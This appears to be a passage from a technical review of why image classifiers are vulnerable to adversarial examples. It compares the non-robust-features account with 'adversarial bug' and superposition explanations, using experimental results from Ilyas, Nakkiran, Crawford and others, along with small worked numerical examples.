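| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.25 | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

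Changing only the training images was enough for ordinary training to produce a fairly robust network, so vulnerability depends partly on the data. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 PGD steps and a different attack loss, never lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. Results were similar when the new network had a different architecture from the network used to make the images, so the images do not simply encode the first network's weights.

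The network trained on the robustified set is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because robustified images differ from ordinary ones. At ε = 0.25, one such network got 77.3% of its own robustified training images right, 62.5% of new robustified images and 48.3% of ordinary test images. The filtering may also be incomplete. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and concluded that robustified sets still contain non-robust features.

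### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The best-known experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough on their own. Ilyas and colleagues assigned each training image a target class. In one version they chose the target at random, and in the other they used the next class on the list, so every cat had the target "deer" and every frog had the target "horse". They then ran 100 steps of PGD, again with a Euclidean limit of 0.5, to make an ordinary network assign the image to its target class, and changed the label to match. The new training set contains pictures that look like cats but are labeled "deer".

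They trained a network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled test images. They repeated the experiment, with a Euclidean limit of 3, on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
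| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet.

These figures are hard to explain if perturbations are meaningless noise that happens to cause errors in one network. With random targets, the visible content of an image gives no information about its label, so the new network would learn nothing that applies to clean images and should do no better than guessing. With fixed targets, it could learn to label images of cats "deer", and would then get nearly every clean image wrong. The clean test images contain no perturbations, so the network can do well on them only if something it learned from the "deer" perturbations also occurs in real pictures of deer.

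The two-feature example shows how this can work. Suppose the attacker shifts feature 2 by −0.2·y in every training input and then reverses every label. For inputs with the new label 1, feature 1 now averages −1 and feature 2 averages 0.1. The best weights for this training set are −1 and 40. The new classifier uses feature 1 backwards, but it uses feature 2 correctly, and feature 2 has a larger effect on the score. On a clean positive input, the score averages −1 + 4 = 3, and accuracy is 91%, although every training label was wrong. If the attacker had reversed the labels without changing feature 2, both weights would be negative and accuracy would be 1.3%.

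With random targets, the new network might also learn a little from robust features, because the perturbation might add a faint but visible trace of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues accept that this leakage gives some accuracy, but it can't explain the result for fixed targets, where robust features point to the wrong label.

Ilyas and colleagues also made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which should yield few useful non-robust features. A network trained on the resulting images reached only 25.2% accuracy with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. In the fixed case, it had mostly learned the swapped labels, since its accuracy was 65.5% when they shifted the test labels by one class in the same way. The network trained on perturbations from an ordinary model scored only 16.2% on the shifted labels, compared with 43.7% on the correct ones.

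The results also don't seem to depend on peculiarities of the CIFAR-10 test set, which researchers have reused for years. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images, the networks reached 55% accuracy with random targets and 44% with fixed ones. Both figures are higher than one would predict from the networks' accuracy on the original test set, given the usual relationship between accuracy on the two sets.

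Other groups have found the same effect, though its size varies. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, reached 46.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 21.9% with fixed ones. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, reached 77.1% and 42.8%. They also found that fixed targets could fail on MNIST digits, where accuracy was 38.4% under a Euclidean limit, 10.3% under a max-norm limit and 0.7% when the attacker could change only a few pixels. In the last case, the network learned the swapped labels almost perfectly. A digit's shape is a simple and reliable cue, and a few altered pixels may not outweigh it.

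The experiment also helps with a gap in the definitions. Under these definitions, the sum of a useful robust feature and a fragile feature that predicts nothing could count as useful and non-robust, because an attacker could reverse the sum by changing only the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a network could not learn to classify clean images from such changes, so the perturbations in their experiment must contain something predictive. They do not claim that every adversarial example uses a predictive feature, and later researchers have constructed some that do not.

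### How this differs from linearity and tilting

According to Ilyas and colleagues, local linearity cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because some adversarial examples violate it and because less linear classifiers are not more robust. But the two accounts are compatible, because linearity concerns how a network combines its inputs and the non-robust-features account concerns which patterns get large weights. In the two-feature example, the classifier is exactly linear and feature 2 is non-robust. With only two inputs, there are no small changes to add up across many pixels, so the vulnerability comes entirely from the weight on feature 2.

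This account conflicts more with Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that adversarial examples come from overfitting. If a boundary tilted to fit accidents of the training sample, the resulting perturbations would carry little information about new images, and a second network could not learn to classify clean test images from them. The same would be true of perturbations produced by the weights that Melamed and colleagues studied, which keep their random starting values. Both effects may still contribute to adversarial examples in some networks, but neither explains the test accuracies of 63.3% and 43.7%.

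### Why perturbations transfer between networks

If non-robust features are patterns in the data, networks trained separately on similar data should learn many of the same ones. An attacker who reverses such a pattern to fool one network will often fool the others too. This would explain Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial digits made for a network trained on one half of MNIST could also fool a network trained on the other half. The account also predicts that the second network will often give the same wrong label as the first.

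Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with five architectures. They used a ResNet-50 to make perturbed and relabelled images with fixed targets, and trained each architecture on them. They also trained each architecture normally and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that were more accurate on clean test images after training on the relabelled images were also fooled more often when trained normally. The relationship also held when an adversarial example counted as successful only if it produced the attacker's chosen label.

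The shared-features explanation predicts this correlation, because an architecture that readily learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features from perturbations should also learn them from ordinary images. But the correlation is based on only five architectures, and another property could affect both measurements. For example, an architecture that processes images much as a ResNet-50 does might learn well from the ResNet-50's perturbations and be easily fooled by them, for reasons unrelated to predictive features in the data.

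This explanation covers more cases than Goodfellow and colleagues' account, which relies on a shared linear component, because two networks can also share a feature that no linear classifier could compute.

### Distance for the attacker and distance for the classifier

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case mathematically, in which the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution, with opposite means and the same variances. The classifier learns these means and variances from the data. It measures distance in each direction relative to the data's standard deviation in that direction, while the attacker's limit uses Euclidean distance. They prove that the mismatch between these two measures makes the classifier vulnerable.

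In the two-feature example, the attacker's measure of distance treats a shift of 0.2 the same in either feature. The classifier's measure is in standard deviations, so the shift is a fifth of a standard deviation in feature 1 and four standard deviations in feature 2. The theorem assumes that the attacker faces a fixed penalty for distance, and gives the resulting increase in the classifier's loss as a function of the variances and the penalty. For a given total variance, the increase is smallest when the variance is equal in all directions, because the two measures of distance then agree up to a constant factor.

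A second theorem describes the effect of training against an attacker with a small Euclidean limit, using a slightly simplified version of the problem. The classifier still learns the true means, but it replaces each variance v with a larger value:

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

Here λ decreases as the attacker's limit grows. When 1/λ is zero, the formula returns v. When it is 0.03, the variance of feature 1 rises only from 1 to 1.06, but that of feature 2 rises from 0.0025 to 0.04. The weights fall from 1 and 40 to 0.94 and 2.5, so the classifier behaves as if feature 2 were much less reliable than it is. Accuracy on clean inputs falls from 98.7% to 89.5%, while accuracy after the attacker's shift of feature 2 rises from 9.0% to 76.7%.

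Robust training lowers accuracy here because the classifier has to give up useful information. This isn't true of every task. Ilyas and colleagues describe another distribution on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training on that distribution yields an accurate but non-robust classifier, while robust training finds the perfectly robust one by leaving out a predictive feature that the classifier doesn't need.

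### Why a network can learn from perturbations

In 2024, Kumano and colleagues gave the first theoretical explanation of how a network can learn what deer look like from images of cats with faint noise added. Their explanation covers networks with one hidden layer and two classes. It assumes that the training images are nearly at right angles to one another as vectors and that training continues indefinitely. By an earlier theorem, such a network gives the same answers as a linear classifier whose weight vector is a weighted sum of the training images, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other.

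The most damaging small change to any image therefore points along this sum, u. To push an image towards target t (1 or −1), the attacker adds εtu. This perturbation is a faint mixture of all the training images, with signs that depend on their correct labels, though it may look like noise.

A second network trained on the altered images also behaves like a linear classifier, and its weight vector is the sum of its own training images, each multiplied by its label t and a positive weight. Each image x contributes

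t(x + εtu) = tx + εu

because t² is 1. The labels cancel out of the perturbation's part, so every image adds the same εu and these contributions build up. When the targets are random, the tx parts have random signs and mostly cancel one another. With enough images, the second network's weight vector therefore points mostly along u, and it gives the same answers as the first network.

The second network can still misclassify a test image that closely resembles a few of the training images, because their wrong labels may determine its output. Kumano and colleagues prove that the two networks agree on most other inputs as the numbers of images and dimensions grow. Their theory also predicts that a network could learn from perturbations added to random noise, without seeing any natural images. With Euclidean perturbations on noise, networks reached 27.9% accuracy on MNIST and 30.2% on Fashion-MNIST,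 a similar dataset of clothing pictures. On CIFAR-10 they did no better than guessing.

The assumption about right angles is unrealistic for large datasets, and it forces the perturbation limit to shrink as the number of images grows. A second paper by the same team, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), drops this assumption and allows any distribution of data, but requires a very wide hidden layer, whose number of units must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of inputs. Training a network this wide hardly changes any individual unit's weights, so few units switch on or off for a given input.

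The perturbation is again approximately a weighted sum of the training images, but the weights now depend on the attacked image. For ReLU units, the weight of each training image is proportional to the chance that a randomly initialised unit is on for both that image and the attacked one. Training images that activate many of the same units as the attacked image therefore contribute more. A noise-like remainder becomes relatively smaller as the number of inputs and the training time increase.

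Kumano and colleagues then prove that the second network gives the same answer as the first on a test input if three conditions hold. The first two require the input to be far enough from the decision boundaries of two simplified functions, one approximating each network, and the third requires these functions to have the same sign. More inputs always make the first two conditions easier to meet. More images, longer training and larger perturbations also help, but only up to a point. In an experiment with artificial data, 100 inputs and 100 hidden units were enough to see the effect, so the proof may require a much larger width than necessary.

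These theorems explain how perturbations can contain information about the classes. They don't show that the information comes from non-robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, and the first paper explicitly leaves that question aside. In a shallow network, u is made of whole training images, so a perturbation could be a faint copy of something people can see. Kumano and colleagues note that deep networks probably use higher-level features that their theory does not cover.

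### Explanations that people can understand

If a network relies on patterns that people cannot recognise, an accurate explanation of its answers has to include them. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as networks rely on non-robust features, explanations of their answers cannot be both faithful to the network and meaningful to humans. They criticise methods that clean up explanations by favouring smooth or natural-looking patterns, because these methods may hide features the network uses.

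In the two-feature example, suppose feature 1 is the shape of an animal's ears and feature 2 is a texture too faint for anyone to see. An explanation that mentions only the ears would be easy to understand. It would correctly predict the classifier's answer for 84% of clean inputs, but for only 24% after the attacker shifts feature 2. A faithful explanation would have to add that the texture has a weight of 40, which would mean little to someone who doesn't know what the texture is.

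This argument holds only if non-robust features are incomprehensible as well as fragile, but the definition requires only fragility. Springer and colleagues think many of these features are more comprehensible than they look. A network might respond to a small part of something recognisable, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. An attacker could easily change that part, and it would look meaningless by itself in a perturbation, but it would normally appear with the rest of the animal.

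To test this, they gave robustified test images to networks trained on perturbed images with random targets. The networks should have learned only non-robust features, and only robust features should be useful in the test images, so the networks would do no better than guessing if the two kinds of feature were unrelated. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10% right, they got between 21% and 23%, depending on the perturbation limit used to train the robust network. Networks trained with fixed targets got 11% to 14%. On nine classes of ImageNet photographs, where guessing would get 11%, the ranges were 24% to 31% for random targets and 22% to 24% for fixed ones.

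These results suggest some connection between the two kinds of feature, but the fixed-target figures for CIFAR-10 are barely above chance. The test also assumes that robustification removes non-robust features that are unrelated to visible ones. If some survive, as Crawford and colleagues found, the networks could score above chance without any such connection. It is therefore unclear how many non-robust features people could learn to recognise.

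Ilyas and colleagues propose building human preferences into training, so that the network has fewer non-robust features to explain. Adversarial training does this to some extent. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), it systematically removes non-robust features, an effect the paper links to how networks store features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) compares maps of the pixels that most influence an ordinary and a robust network on medical scans of organs, and describes the robust network's maps as more anatomically meaningful. But these maps explain the robust network. The ordinary network, which is often more accurate on clean images, still depends on the features that such an explanation would leave out.

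## Adversarial examples that use no predictive feature

Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues show that many perturbations, though not necessarily all, contain patterns that help to classify clean images. An attacker might instead exploit a quirk of one trained network that is unrelated to the classes. Crawford and colleagues call the result an adversarial bug.

Tanay and Griffin's classifier with the score x₁ + 20x₂ can be attacked through x₂, which doesn't predict the class. The weight of 20 is an accident of training, because x₂ is always 0 in the data. At (1, 0), an attacker can lower x₂ by 0.06, which takes the score from 1 to −0.2. Suppose four retrained copies give x₂ weights of −15, −8, 3 and 12. Their scores at the altered input are 1.9, 1.48, 0.82 and 0.28, so all four still classify it correctly. By contrast, the weight of 40 in the two-feature example would be about the same in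 every copy, because feature 2 predicts the class.

### Examples built not to transfer

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed how to construct adversarial examples that use no predictive feature. The article was one of six comments on Ilyas and colleagues' paper that the online journal *Distill* published in August 2019. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more networks of the same kind from different random starting weights. An ordinary PGD step lowers the attacked network's loss for the target label, while Nakkiran's step lowers the sum of that loss and the other ten networks' average loss for the correct label.

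For example, PGD may make a network classify a dog as a plane partly by making the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. The copies would also respond to the blue, which would raise their loss for "dog". The modified attack therefore has to find changes that affect only the attacked network.

Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained network that was not among the ten. He also repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. Under "shifted labels" in the table, labelling a test image of a cat "deer" counts as correct.

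| Limit and attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the examples | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm 8/255, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Max norm 8/255, modified | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Euclidean 2.5, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Euclidean 2.5, modified | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified examples almost never fooled the new network, and a network trained on them learned the swapped labels and almost nothing correct about clean images. The same would happen with the linear classifier above. After relabelling, the input (1, −0.06) has the label −1 and (−1, 0.06) has the label 1. A classifier that learns from both coordinates will associate positive x₁ with −1 and negative x₁ with 1. On clean inputs x₂ is 0, so it cannot correct this error.

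In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that bugs exist and say they never meant to rule them out. They claim that networks would still be vulnerable if every bug were fixed, because some adversarial examples exploit useful features. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples fit the relationship they had found across five architectures, in which a new network learns little from examples that transfer poorly.

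*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* is less convincing when it argues that networks trained on relabelled images prefer non-robust features to visible ones. This was true in the paper's own experiment and in Nakkiran's replication with a Euclidean limit. With a max-norm limit, however, Nakkiran's network followed the visible content more often, even for ordinary PGD examples. The basic effect is still well supported. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Nakkiran and another commenter, Gabriel Goh, were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the effect with their own code.

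### Leaked features and copied networks

Goh examined how much robust features leak into the relabelled images when the targets are random. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling alone makes it useless for predicting the new labels, but an attack that moves it by 0.1 towards each new label gives it an average correlation of 0.1 with those labels. A network could learn from this correlation even though the feature keeps its original sign in every image.

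In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this leakage by training a linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only the ten class scores of a robust linear classifier as features. With random targets, it classified 23.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues' total for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%; the 88% that Goh uses for comparison matches their result for Restricted ImageNet. Counting only accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing, these features can account for about a quarter of the effect. This is a lower bound, since a deep robust network might find more leakage. With fixed targets, the same method reached 6.81% accuracy, which is worse than guessing.

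*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) offers a different explanation: the new network learns from the old network's mistakes. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, used it to relabel the training images and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another experiment, he relabelled pictures of clothing with the predictions of a network trained on MNIST digits. A new network trained on these pictures classified 91% of real digits correctly.

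Wallace concludes that this kind of learning does not require adversarial perturbations. Wrong labels can carry information about the network that produced them, and a second network trained on them can partly reconstruct the first. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is compatible with their account. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass "frog" because of the green background, the label teaches a real but imperfect association between green backgrounds and frogs. A copy of a network can classify new images well only if the original used features that work on new images.

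Nakkiran's examples also count against a pure copying explanation. Their labels match the attacked network's outputs almost perfectly, as the labels of PGD examples do, but a network trained on them does not reproduce the attacked network's behaviour on clean images. Matching labels are therefore not enough, and the content of the perturbations also matters.

### Which features count as real

Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. In Tanay and Griffin's example, x₁ is robust and x₁ + 20x₂ is not, but they are equal whenever x₂ is 0. Taken literally, the definition therefore implies that every dataset has useful non-robust features, even if nothing in the data is fragile.

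Nakkiran's own example is a dataset of nearly black and nearly white images, with pixel values within 0.1 of −1 or 1 and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. It was robust after one pass through the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, it had to give opposite answers to nearly identical images, which requires a very steep function. Overfitting can therefore make a deep network vulnerable, as Tanay and Griffin suspected.

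Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, distinguishes two ways a linear feature can be both useful and fragile. It can mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, as x₁ + 20x₂ does, or it can add up many weak signals. A feature's worst-case usefulness is its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty. Under a max-norm limit of ε, the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, divided by the feature's standard deviation. Suppose 100 pixels vary independently, each with a mean of 0.1·y and a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel has a usefulness of only 0.10, while their sum has 0.71. If an attacker can change each pixel by 0.2, the sum's worst-case usefulness is −0.71.

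Only the sum of weak signals contains fragile information about the class. The relabelling experiment can distinguish this sum from the mixed feature, but Goh notes that no concise definition does so yet.

Li, Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), counting a feature as truly useful only if it also works under other training objectives. They used three objectives that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal representations to altered versions of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise. They trained networks on robust and non-robust image sets like those of Ilyas and colleagues, then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal representation.

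The ratios below are each method's accuracy divided by the same method's accuracy on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any objective was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust set had ratios of 0.645 with ordinary supervised training, 0.141 with diffusion and 0.074 with contrastive learning. Adversarial examples also transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same architecture trained with different objectives.

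Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. But their test requires more than Ilyas and colleagues claimed, which was only that these features predict the label. An image in the non-robust set still looks like its randomly chosen starting picture, so a network trained without labels would be expected to represent that picture much more than the faint pattern that matches the label. The poor transfer also depends partly on the attack's design. Attacks on the contrastive objective reduced a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simpler attack that pushed the representation away from its clean value reduced it to 33.2%. The results do show that non-robust features depend on the training objective as well as on the data.

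### How many ordinary adversarial examples are bugs

Nakkiran had to design his bugs, which leaves open how often an ordinary attack produces them. Crawford and colleagues estimate this by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaging their outputs. They then compare the average output p for the clean image with the average output q for the altered one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

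JS(p, q) = √(½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)), where m = (p + q)/2

The sums run over the classes. The result is divided by the average distance between clean images of two classes, the original one and the one the attacked network now predicts. A value of 1 means the perturbation changes the copies' answers as much as replacing an ordinary cat with an ordinary dog would. A value near 0 means the copies hardly respond to the perturbation.

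For example, suppose the copies normally assign 95% probability to the right class in a two-class task. If an attack reduces this to 90%, the normalised distance is 0.096, just below 0.10, the highest threshold Crawford and colleagues use. If it reduces this to 80%, the distance is about 0.23. The threshold is strict enough that this second example would not count as a bug, even though the copies still classify it correctly with some confidence.

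The attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 used 100 steps of PGD aimed at a chosen wrong label, and only those that changed the network's answer were measured. For this network and three others trained differently, the table gives the share of measured attacks with a distance below 0.10, followed by the network's accuracy under attack.

| Max-norm limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Ordinary training on a robust dataset | Adversarial training |
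|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% (66.5%) | 27.8% (79.1%) | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% (3.7%) | 16.2% (7.5%) | 40.3% (42.2%) | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% (0.7%) | 3.8% (0.7%) | 30.9% (9.3%) | 42.8% (78.8%) |
| 8/255 | 0.2% (0.7%) | 0.2% (0.6%) | 9.6% (2.0%) | 36.6% (61.6%) |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5% (14.2%) |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5% (1.4%) |

For the ordinary network, almost two thirds of successful attacks at the smallest limit were bugs by this measure, and almost none were at 8/255. Bugs still exist at the larger limit, since an example within 1/255 of an image is also within 8/255 of it, and Nakkiran's attack found them for nearly every image at 8/255. PGD finds other adversarial examples at that limit, so the percentages describe only the examples it finds, not all those it could find.

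The number of bugs rose at first, even as their share of successful attacks fell. The network got 94.1% of clean images right, so at 1/255 the attack turned about 28% of all test images from right to wrong, and bugs made up roughly 18% of all test images. At 3/255, bugs made up about 36% of all test images because far more attacks succeeded.

Adversarial training gives some protection against bugs, although their share in the table looks high. At 3/255, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 83.2%, so bugs affected at most about 5% of images. The ordinary network showed the same pattern on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the share below 0.10 fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

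### Checks on the measure

Crawford and colleagues repeated Nakkiran's training experiment with their own non-transferring examples. With random targets, networks trained on these examples reached 11.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 62.0% for networks trained on ordinary PGD examples. With fixed targets, the accuracies were 7.8% and 33.4%. The new networks learned almost nothing useful from perturbations that did not transfer.

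A second check altered the adversarial examples with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. These alterations encourage a network to use features that survive them. At a limit of 16/255, ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time after being altered. Non-transferring examples kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the original image's label. Most of the non-transferring examples therefore work only if the pixels are almost exactly where the attacker put them. However, the attacker had not tried to make them survive the alterations, so the result does not show that random cropping is a reliable defence.

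The measure depends on networks trained from different starting weights having similar decision boundaries. Crawford and colleagues expect this not to hold for some architectures and datasets, especially where performance varies a lot between training runs. They also think that bugs and feature-based examples lie on a continuum, and that even an attack designed to avoid predictive features may change those features a little.

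If the assumption fails, the measure can be wrong in both directions. The copies share an architecture and training images, so they may also share quirks that predict nothing about new images. An attack on such a quirk would look like an attack on a predictive feature. One network may also learn a predictive feature that its copies do not use, and an attack on that feature would look like a bug.

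Springer and colleagues give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. If, as they think, many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, one network might rely on a cat's whiskers and another on its nose. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on images made to carry another network's features. It classified 58.3% correctly when the other network was also an ordinary ResNet-50, but 79.9% when the other had been made slightly robust, with a Euclidean limit of 1/16. Ordinary networks therefore seem to share fewer features with each other than with slightly robust ones. Attacks designed on slightly robust networks also transferred better, particularly when they aimed at a chosen label.

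If whiskers and noses divide up this way, some of the examples that count as bugs at 1/255 may exploit real features that the copies happened not to learn. The training experiment only partly addresses this possibility, because it used examples designed not to transfer. Crawford and colleagues do not report the same test for the low-scoring examples that PGD finds by itself.

### Sharpness

In the cases that Crawford and colleagues plotted, an adversarial bug sat in a narrow dip in the loss for its wrong label, so a small step in a random direction raised the loss steeply. Around an example that exploited shared features, the loss changed about as gently as around a clean image. This fits the result with random flips and crops, since a small alteration can easily move an image out of a narrow dip.

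Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs at a limit of 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. On SVHN, it almost eliminated bugs at every limit tested.

Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that sharpness-aware training works like adversarial training and leads networks to learn more robust features. To test this, Crawford and colleagues computed attacks from copies of a network, so that the attacks had to use features the copies shared, and measured the smallest perturbation that fooled the original. On CIFAR-10, this averaged 0.013 in the max norm for both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, and 0.051 for adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training therefore removes many bugs but leaves the features as fragile as before. One plausible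 reason is that it penalises behaviour that depends on exact weight values, and this dependence also makes an adversarial example specific to one training run.

### Why robust datasets give limited robustness

Bugs might also explain why training on a robust dataset works much less well than adversarial training. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, the adversarially trained network got 61.6% of images right at a max-norm limit of 8/255, while a network trained normally on the robust dataset got 2.0%. This test is harder than the one Ilyas and colleagues used, because that limit allows a Euclidean change of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than three times their largest limit of 0.5.

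Li and colleagues had also found little robustness. A network trained with labels on a robust dataset had 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack with a max-norm limit of 4/255. They concluded that robust features are not enough and that training must also correct weaknesses in the model itself. If those weaknesses were bugs, most successful attacks on such a network should be bugs too.

Crawford and colleagues, however, found that at 8/255, only 9.6% of successful attacks on the network trained on the robust dataset had a distance below 0.10. They then made another dataset from this network's last hidden layer, using the procedure that had produced the robust one. If the network had learned robust features, the new images should have looked like their target classes. Instead they mostly resembled their random starting images, as images made from an ordinary network do. This is a judgement by eye,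 but it agrees with the measurements.

They attribute the gap to entanglement. A robustified picture of a cat still includes whiskers, and a network trained on it normally can rely on the whiskers alone. The dataset cannot ensure that a network uses the whole cat, because features depend on how the network processes an image as well as on what the image contains. Adversarial training directly penalises reliance on the whiskers.

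### Whether the mechanism is the same

An attacker can produce both bugs and feature-based adversarial examples without leaving the clean input's linear region. In both linear examples, a single formula applies to every input, whether the attacker changes the predictive feature 2 or the unused input x₂. Knowing that an adversarial example shares a region with the clean input is therefore not enough to tell which kind it is.

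The two kinds of adversarial example differ in whether an explanation based on predictive features still works after the attack. In the two-feature example, the explanation lists both features with their weights and correctly predicts the classifier's wrong answer. In the example with x₁ + 20x₂, ordinary data would lead an engineer to list only x₁. That explanation fits every clean input, but at the altered input it predicts a score of 1 where the classifier gives −0.2, because it omits the weight on x₂ that the attack exploits.

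ARC's approach to detecting anomalies would also treat the two cases differently. Mark Xu's rule, which flags changes in anything that was constant in the trusted inputs, would catch the change in x₂. Feature 2 varies normally between the classes, so its new value would not look unusual on its own. Bugs in deep networks are unlikely to depend on one constant input, so they are harder to isolate than the bug in this example.

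Retraining also affects the two kinds of adversarial example differently. In Nakkiran's tests, between 52% and 82% of ordinary PGD examples still produced the attacker's chosen label in a newly trained network, so retraining would leave many feature-based weaknesses in place. Almost none of the bugs built for the old network would work on the new one, but an attacker with access to the new weights could look for others. Evidence about a predictive feature can therefore carry over from one training run to another, whereas engineers have to look for bugs in the particular weights they intend to use.

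## Interference between features stored in superposition

An adversarial bug uses no predictive pattern in the data, so it must exploit something about how one trained network stores or combines what it has learned. One candidate is superposition, in which a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The features then overlap, and a change in one slightly changes the readings of others. Some researchers think this overlap causes many adversarial examples, including some that other accounts attribute to non-robust features.

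### More features than dimensions

On this account, a network represents each feature by a direction in a layer's activations. In a layer with two units, the activations are points in a plane and each feature is an arrow in that plane. When a feature is present, the network adds its arrow, scaled by the feature's strength, to the activations. A later layer reads the feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the same arrow. Features don't affect each other's readings if their arrows are at right angles, but a plane has room for only two arrows at right angles to each other.

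Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that are asked to store more features than this. Each network compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild x:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, and interference is the false reading that one active feature causes in another. How a network stored five features in two dimensions depended on how often the features were zero. When they were rarely zero, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon.

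Suppose the arrows in the pentagon have length 1 and every bias is −0.31. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, its two neighbours get readings of 0.31, which the bias cancels. The other two get −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero. But if the first and third features are both active at strength 1, their outputs are zero, while the second feature, which is absent, has an output of 0.31. Such errors add little to the training loss if features are rarely active at the same time.

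Larger layers can hold many more features with only small overlaps, because the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own unit. They also report preliminary evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples, but warn that it is very unclear which of their findings apply to real networks.

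### How small overlaps defeat the bias

Suppose a target feature has a bias of −0.3, and many other features each overlap with it by 0.1. On a clean input, the target is absent and two of the other features are active at strength 1. Their interference totals 0.2, which the bias suppresses, so the target's output is correctly zero.

An attacker now adds 400 other features at a strength of 0.01 each. Each contributes 0.001 to the target's reading, but together they contribute 0.4. The total is 0.6, and after the bias the target's reading is 0.3, although the target is still absent. If a later layer uses the target as evidence for "dog", the network may now classify the input as a dog. The clean input has a length of √2, or 1.41, and the addition has a length of 0.01 × √400 = 0.2, about a seventh as long.

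A perturbation of the same length could have added the target feature itself at strength 0.2, but this would have raised its reading by only 0.2. Faking the feature in this layer therefore takes a smaller perturbation than adding it. Random signs would not work either, because the 400 contributions would mostly cancel, as they do in a linear classifier.

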